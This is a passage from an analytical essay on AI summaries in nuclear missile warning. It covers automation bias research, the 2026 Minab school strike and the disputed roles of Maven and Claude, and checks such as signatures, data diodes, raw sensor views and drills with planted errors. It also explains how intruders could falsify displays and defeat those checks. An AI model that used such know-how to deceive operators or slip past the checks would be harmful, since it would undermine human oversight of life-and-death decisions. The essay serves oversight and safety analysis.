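which is a probability of about 0.09 per cent, or one in 1,100. The software has recognised the pattern just as well as before, but a reader who took the 90 per cent at face value would be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Engineers know how to correct for this if they know the true frequency. For nuclear attack they can only guess it, and the right guess is higher in a crisis than on a quiet day.

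An intruder makes matters worse, because a score that is well calibrated on genuine data may not be calibrated on data chosen to deceive. If the intruder forged a satellite report and a matching radar track, the software would probably give a high score, since agreement between two kinds of sensor is normally strong evidence.

### Do people question AI advice?

A wrong summary does less harm if its readers doubt it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

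In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias and distrust of AI in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Task difficulty and people's self-confidence also made a difference.

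If warning crews follow the same curve, a short course on AI could make them trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. But the participants were members of the public with no training in the work and nothing at stake, whereas warning crews are used to false reports. The experiment also predates the current models. People who have used a very capable AI for two years may have more reason to trust it, and may also have lost the habit of checking it.

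Experienced people can struggle too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a July 2025 exercise in which leaders of AI companies and former senior officials worked through a crisis together. As the organisers pushed AI tools deeper into the decisions, confusion grew, "but not in the intended ways". This is the organisers' anecdote, and the exercise had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the same people would have done better without AI.

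### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children. The role of AI in the strike is still unsettled, though many accounts treat it as a case of automation bias. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

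The best-supported part of the story is an old database entry. The site had once been a military facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a software tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the information never reached commanders. Like the frozen rotor speeds at Natanz, the entry no longer matched real conditions.

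AI's contribution is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Maven included the site among its recommended targets and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. The software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used with Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it did not directly create targets.

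If Maven worked from the old entry, its recommendation may have matched the database exactly. Checking the recommendation against the database would then have made the mistake look correct. Only a fresh look at the site, or the analyst's note, could have corrected it.

Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform repeatedly warned staff to verify old intelligence again, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the staff had a reason for doubt on their screens, and haste may explain more of the error than misplaced trust in the software. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up the same kind of error. That seems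 a fair reading of Minab, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the error was due to automation bias.

### AI as a detector of false data

People who read sensor data directly also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. No AI was involved, and O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. A fair evaluation of an AI summary would compare it with what a tired or frightened crew would make of the data in three minutes.

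Software can compare sources much faster than a crew can. With 20 channels there are 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 / 2). A crew member taking ten seconds per pair would need almost 32 minutes, by which time a missile from Russia would have landed. A computer can make all 190 comparisons every time new data arrive. In June 1980, a program monitoring every command post's screen would have detected at once that they showed different numbers.

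This could help especially against concealment, because software can check the data without waiting for an alarm. Suppose an intruder replaced one satellite's images with a recording from the day before. The screen would show no sign of an attack, but it would also show the previous day's clouds. A program that compared those clouds with images from a weather satellite could detect the mismatch within minutes. DIU also wants its system to store several years of data, which would allow a search for readings that repeat too exactly, as the 21-second loop in Stuxnet did.

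Agahi suggests that AI could also look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to a malfunction, and compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier ones. Both checks would have been relevant to past false alarms. Experts suggested to the *Los Angeles Times* that automatically comparing the target list with a public map might have flagged the school at Minab for a person to review. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September 2026 that US Central Command had since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

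These are proposals and early uses. AI has already helped researchers decipher fast16, but they had years to study a copy of the malware. A warning centre would need an answer within minutes from data alone, and some deceptions leave no trace in the data. If an intruder controlled every channel that the software compared, all 190 comparisons would look normal.

A detector can also hide real events, because software that removes false tracks from the screen may remove real ones by mistake. Suppose it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine missiles. If the errors were independent, it would drop about two missiles from an attack of 200, and the crew would still see the rest. But the errors may have a common cause. If the missiles were a new type that flew differently from every example in the training data, the software could reject all 200.

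The harm depends on what the software does with the tracks it rejects. If it only marks them as doubtful, a crew that disagrees can still raise the alarm. If it deletes them or leaves them out of its summary, the crew sees the same display as on an uneventful night.

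## What would let operators check a display or an AI summary?

A check can expose a false display only if its evidence reaches operators through a channel the deception has not compromised, and in time to affect their decision. Verifying where data came from is quick and cheap, but finding out whether the data are true usually takes separate equipment or another person.

### Instruments outside the computers

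A hardwired gauge connects a sensor directly to a dial, with no software in between, so code in a controller cannot alter the reading. At Natanz, a dial with its own pressure sensor would have shown the gas pressure rising while the screens replayed their 21-second loop. But a dial wired to the existing sensors might have shown nothing unusual, if Langner is right that the attackers had corrupted the sensors' calibration.

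Simple equipment can mislead people too, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did without any help from a computer.

Gauges also drift, so somebody has to decide how large a difference between dial and screen should raise an alarm. Suppose each has a typical random error of 1 per cent, following a bell curve. The two will then typically differ by about 1.4 per cent. An alarm set at 3 per cent would go off falsely in about one comparison in 30. Setting it at 5 per cent would cut that to about one in 2,500, but an intruder could then falsify the screen by 4 per cent and usually escape notice.

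Nuclear regulators recognise that systems sharing the same software could fail together. Since 1993, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy has been that a power plant with computerised protection should also have displays and manual controls that are independent of those computers and work differently. The commissioners kept this expectation when they revised the policy in 2023, but they let applicants propose another approach that is about as safe. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) requires designers to consider how diversity, redundancy and physical separation can protect against common-cause failures.

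Diverse equipment works well against programming errors because two differently built systems are unlikely to contain the same one. An intruder can still attack both systems, but has to study each separately, which takes more time and expertise. The owner also has to buy, test and maintain two systems and train people on both.

A satellite's output is already digital when it reaches the ground, so missile warning has no equivalent of a dial on a pipe. The nearest thing is a direct line like those Strategic Air Command used in November 1979 to receive some sensor data without going through NORAD's computers.

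### Signatures, one-way links and phone calls

A digital signature lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. The sensor holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to calculate a code from each reading. The receiver tests the code with a matching public key. If an intruder on the network changes a reading from 9 to 5, the code fails the test. Signatures would stop forged messages like those in the Maroochy water breach, as long as the attacker had not stolen a key.

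A recording of signed readings still carries valid signatures, so each signature must also cover a time or serial number. It also matters which device signs. If the controllers at Natanz had signed the readings, Stuxnet's code inside them could have had the replayed values signed as new. If the sensors had signed them, the replayed values would have failed the check, but wrong readings from a falsely calibrated sensor would still have passed, because a signature proves only where a reading came from.

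Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second. The bigger risk is that an expired key or a wrong clock can make the receiver reject genuine data, possibly during an attack. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon listed authentication and data integrity among the problems it was working on for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, who quote the review, conclude that technical security measures are essential but cannot give enough confidence by themselves.

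A data diode is a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. In a common design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a light detector. A plant can use one to send readings to head office while preventing anyone there, including an intruder, from sending commands back. If the link instead carries sensor data into a warning centre, an intruder inside the centre cannot use it to report what he has found. That would hinder an attacker who needs to monitor and adjust his deception.

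A diode passes false readings as easily as real ones, and malware can arrive with the data. A diode also would not have kept out Stuxnet if the worm arrived on a USB drive. The receiver cannot ask the sender to resend a missing message, so the sender has to number its messages or repeat them.

By phoning a sensor site, the crew can consult a person who may be looking at different equipment. The call would expose data that somebody altered between the site and the warning centre. But if the person at the radar reads aloud the processed report his computer just sent, the call confirms only that the report arrived. To check the report itself, he has to look at something closer to the antenna's own signal. Because software can now imitate a voice, the crew must also verify who is speaking, and doing so with code words adds a few seconds.

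The call could even go to the supposed attacker. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A government that had launched missiles would probably deny it, so a denial is weak evidence. An explanation the crew can test, such as the time and place of a rocket launch, would be stronger evidence.

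### Links from a summary to its sources

An AI summary can link each claim to its source data. An operator who reads that an object is rising from the North Atlantic can then click on the sentence to open the radar track. This protects well against invented details, because an invented object has no track, but not against omissions, which leave no sentence to click on, or false tracks already in the data.

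Some systems instead explain in a few lines how the software reached its conclusion, but such explanations have a disappointing record. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve their joint performance. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

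Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offered a reason in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced misplaced trust when they made the AI's answer much easier to check than the maze was to solve. When reading the explanation took as much effort as doing the task, people tended not to bother with it. The null results in other studies may partly come from explanations that didn't save people any work.

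*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied 308 people who answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones.

None of these participants was a warning officer with three minutes to decide, and the models were weaker than today's, which may have made the AI's mistakes easier to spot. Still, the results bear on the safeguards that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wants in its space-threat software, which has to show its reasoning and record where its information came from. The evidence is stronger for recording sources, provided that an operator can open the source in a second or two and understand it at a glance, than for showing reasoning, since a page of it might make a wrong alert more persuasive.

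### Raw views and second systems

A raw view shows sensor data that the model has not selected or rewritten, such as the infrared image itself. It would reveal what a summary left out, which a source link cannot do. The image must reach operators without passing through the model's computers, and something other than the model must choose which area it shows. Otherwise, software that has missed a launch in one place may display a genuine image of another.

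Checking a raw view takes attention and skill. An analyst who opens infrared images only in emergencies may mistake a cloud for a missile, so a warning centre that relied on summaries would have to keep some people working from images just to maintain their skill. And if an intruder has falsified the image before it reaches the screen, even the best analyst will confirm the false report.

The centre could also have a second system, built by a different team, summarise the same data. The two teams may still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. Knight and Leveson tested for such shared mistakes in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a simplified missile-defence program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Across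 a million test cases, several versions failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain.

Two language models may have more in common than those 27 programs, since developers train them on much of the same text. If each model misses 1 per cent of real launches and their errors are independent, both would miss about one launch in 10,000. But if the second model misses 30 per cent of the launches that the first misses, both would miss about one in 330. Adding the second model would then reduce missed launches about three-fold instead of a hundred-fold. A different kind of system, perhaps one that applies fixed rules about brightness and speed, would probably share fewer errors with the first model.

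When systems or sensors disagree, the screen should say so. Fusion software normally resolves a conflict and shows the most likely picture, which can hide the very mismatch that would have warned the crew. Displaying each mismatch stops that, but it can also produce a lot of noise. Take 20 channels, which make 190 pairs, and suppose a computer compares every pair every ten seconds. Even if an innocent mismatch turns up in only one comparison in 10,000, the crew would see

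190 × 8,640 × 0.0001 = 164 mismatches a day,

or about seven an hour. Crews would soon stop looking. The designers could show only mismatches that last for a minute, at the price of a minute's delay, or only those that would change the assessment. None of this helps against an intruder who controls both channels.

### Drills with planted errors

Operators who can check a display or an AI summary may not do so. Managers can test this by planting errors in an exercise, for example by removing one launch from an AI summary and watching whether anyone opens the raw image.

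Planted errors may also keep people alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-ray images of airport bags. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Airports try to counter this with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images and then shows the screener that they were fake.

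It takes many drills to learn how good a crew is. A crew that finds nine errors out of ten might have a true success rate of anything from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews find at least nine in ten, they would have to find 29 in a row (0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times is 0.047). The drills would also have to include many kinds of error, since a crew that has learned to spot missing launches may not notice that a radar has stopped working.

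Drills carry risks too. Planted errors belong on a separate system, as the false alarm of November 1979 showed. Crews that drill often may also mistake a real anomaly for a drill. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who set up the Pentagon's joint AI centre, calls exercises crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

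### Which checks fit into three minutes?

The table shows the steps the American warning team might take in its reported three minutes after a satellite report of missiles rising from Russia. Only the three-minute total comes from a published account. The duration of each step is an assumption, and in the real procedure the steps may overlap or come in a different order.

| Step | Assumed duration | Time on the clock at the end |
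|---|---|---|
| Read the first report | 15 seconds | 0:15 |
| Confirm that the sensors and data lines are working | 20 seconds | 0:35 |
| Compare the report with other satellites and with radar | 60 seconds | 1:35 |
| Agree on what the event is | 30 seconds | 2:05 |
| Brief the commander, who gives an assessment | 40 seconds | 2:45 |

That leaves 15 seconds. The next table takes the checks one at a time, again with assumed durations.

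| Check | Assumed duration | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Verify signatures on the data | Under 1 second | Yes, automatically |
| Flag a disagreement between sensors | 1 second, plus 10 to read it | Yes |
| Open the source behind one claim | 15 seconds | Yes, for one claim |
| Examine one raw infrared image | 30 seconds | Only if a second person does it during the comparison |
| Phone one sensor site | 45 seconds | Only if a second person does it during the comparison |
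| Phone five radar sites in turn | 225 seconds | No |
| Ask five sites in turn on an open line | 50 seconds | Yes, during the comparison |

In the last two rows, operators ask the same people the same question. An open line makes an otherwise impossible check possible because nobody has to dial, wait or prove who he is at each site. This kind of preparation matters more than the speed of the check. Checking a raw image adds almost no time to the three minutes if the image is already on a second screen and an analyst is watching it.

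Operators have time for some checks that cannot yet produce evidence. While the missiles are below the radars' horizon, calling the five sites cannot confirm or rule out an attack. Operators can more usefully check the satellite data, for example by examining the raw image and comparing it with data from a second satellite that views the same area and reports through a different ground station.

The crew can therefore send its first assessment on time and say what it could not yet check. A commander learns more from "Two satellites show a launch, but radar cannot detect it yet" than from a confidence score of 90 per cent.

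### Do governments promise a means of checking?

Nearly all the promises governments have made about people, AI and nuclear weapons concern who decides. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024), but it does not cover the information behind the decision.

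The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is broader and vaguer. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In China's account, Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither account mentions nuclear weapons or what the people involved should be able to see. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

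American law comes a little closer. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, sets a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including how the weapons function, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the need for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The validation safeguard covers orders from commanders, but the section has no equivalent for the warnings that reach them, although it mentions early-warning networks as a place where AI could improve security.

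At this year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. The wording appears in the notes to Kimball (2026), *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association. The pledge covers warning crews, because they inform the president. But an officer who reads an AI summary aloud would satisfy it, even if he had seen no sensor data. The wording was also in the State Department's 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI, but is missing from the published version.

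How to check an AI summary is becoming a more practical question. Kimball quotes Admiral Correll of US Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it interpret large streams of data. Correll did not say that the command uses them for missile warning.

The most useful text is a draft set of rules for autonomous weapons and military AI that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The rules would forbid AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. They would also require systems to give the people in control "adequate monitoring data", let them take over manually, and keep records of how the software chose targets. Testers would have to try the systems against adversaries who adapt, and the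 Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses.

Operators may be able to use monitoring data to check a display or an AI summary, but that depends on what counts as adequate data, since another AI-written panel might qualify. It is also unclear whether the rules would cover a console that directs no weapon. The office that would do the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

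No government has had to say in detail what human control requires. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds no shared understanding of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control". Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches weapons by itself, though they have not formally committed to renouncing one. Disavowal is easy because few generals want such a machine. Requiring a separate raw view in every warning centre would cost money and constrain designs that the armed forces do want.

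### Fail-safe reviews

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called on every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic checks on whether nuclear systems are safe against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, human judgement stays central and testers can validate the technology. She says AI may undermine all three assumptions. Her proposal also includes AI used in intelligence analysis and decision support, which promises about launch decisions do not cover.

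A review can find out whether a crew has any way to check a display or an AI summary, though it does not provide one. Reviewers with access to the real system could trace a warning from the satellite to the president and mark each point where the only copy of the evidence passes through one piece of software. They could then run a drill with an error planted at one of those points. Outsiders lack the access to do this, and contractors have little reason to.

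A review's usefulness would depend on its powers and on who read the results. A secret report that nobody has to act on might change nothing. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* goes further and proposes that military officials report regularly on their AI tools, with independent audits. Other countries would still have to take much of this on trust. As FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* points out, a country may have no way to verify that people control another country's weapons. Publishing a full list of safeguards would also show intruders what they had to defeat.

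### Is a decision human if nobody can check the facts?

Critics of the current promises argue that a person who cannot test a warning adds very little to it. Suppose an officer sees only the output of software that produces both true and false warnings. If he accepts every warning, the errors are the same as they would be without him. If he rejects one in ten at random, he stops a tenth of the false warnings and a tenth of the true ones. Without more information, he can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Kimball calls the human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient", and an article in War on the Rocks argues that ruling out autonomous launch does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended one.

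The argument goes slightly too far if it means such a person is useless. Background knowledge is also information, and Petrov had to rely largely on his in the first minutes. But it offers little protection against an intruder who knows what the officer expects to see.

One objection is that checks can delay or weaken a valid warning. A president may have less than ten minutes to decide, and a 30-second check would use more than a twentieth of that. Checks can also raise false doubts. If each of five independent checks has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly contradicting a valid warning, the chance that at least one will do so is 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵). An adversary could try to create such doubt by corrupting a check rather than the warning.

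This is a good reason to run checks in parallel, prepare them in advance and decide beforehand what a contradiction will mean. It is a weaker reason to skip them, because submarines at sea could still retaliate after a late warning, whereas a false warning that somebody believes could start a war.

AI might ease the conflict. The same FAS paper suggests that faster processing of satellite and radar data could give leaders more time. Crews could use the time saved to check a raw image and make a phone call. But commanders could instead shorten the procedure by the same amount, and Williams warns of timelines so compressed that people have to rely on AI just to keep up.

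Governments could also directly lengthen the time leaders have to decide. In 2018, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommended that the United States develop options for giving leaders more time because of cyber threats to early warning. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Neither proposal covers raw views or open phone lines, but a president who did not have to decide within ten minutes could wait for the radar data and for the second and third phone calls.
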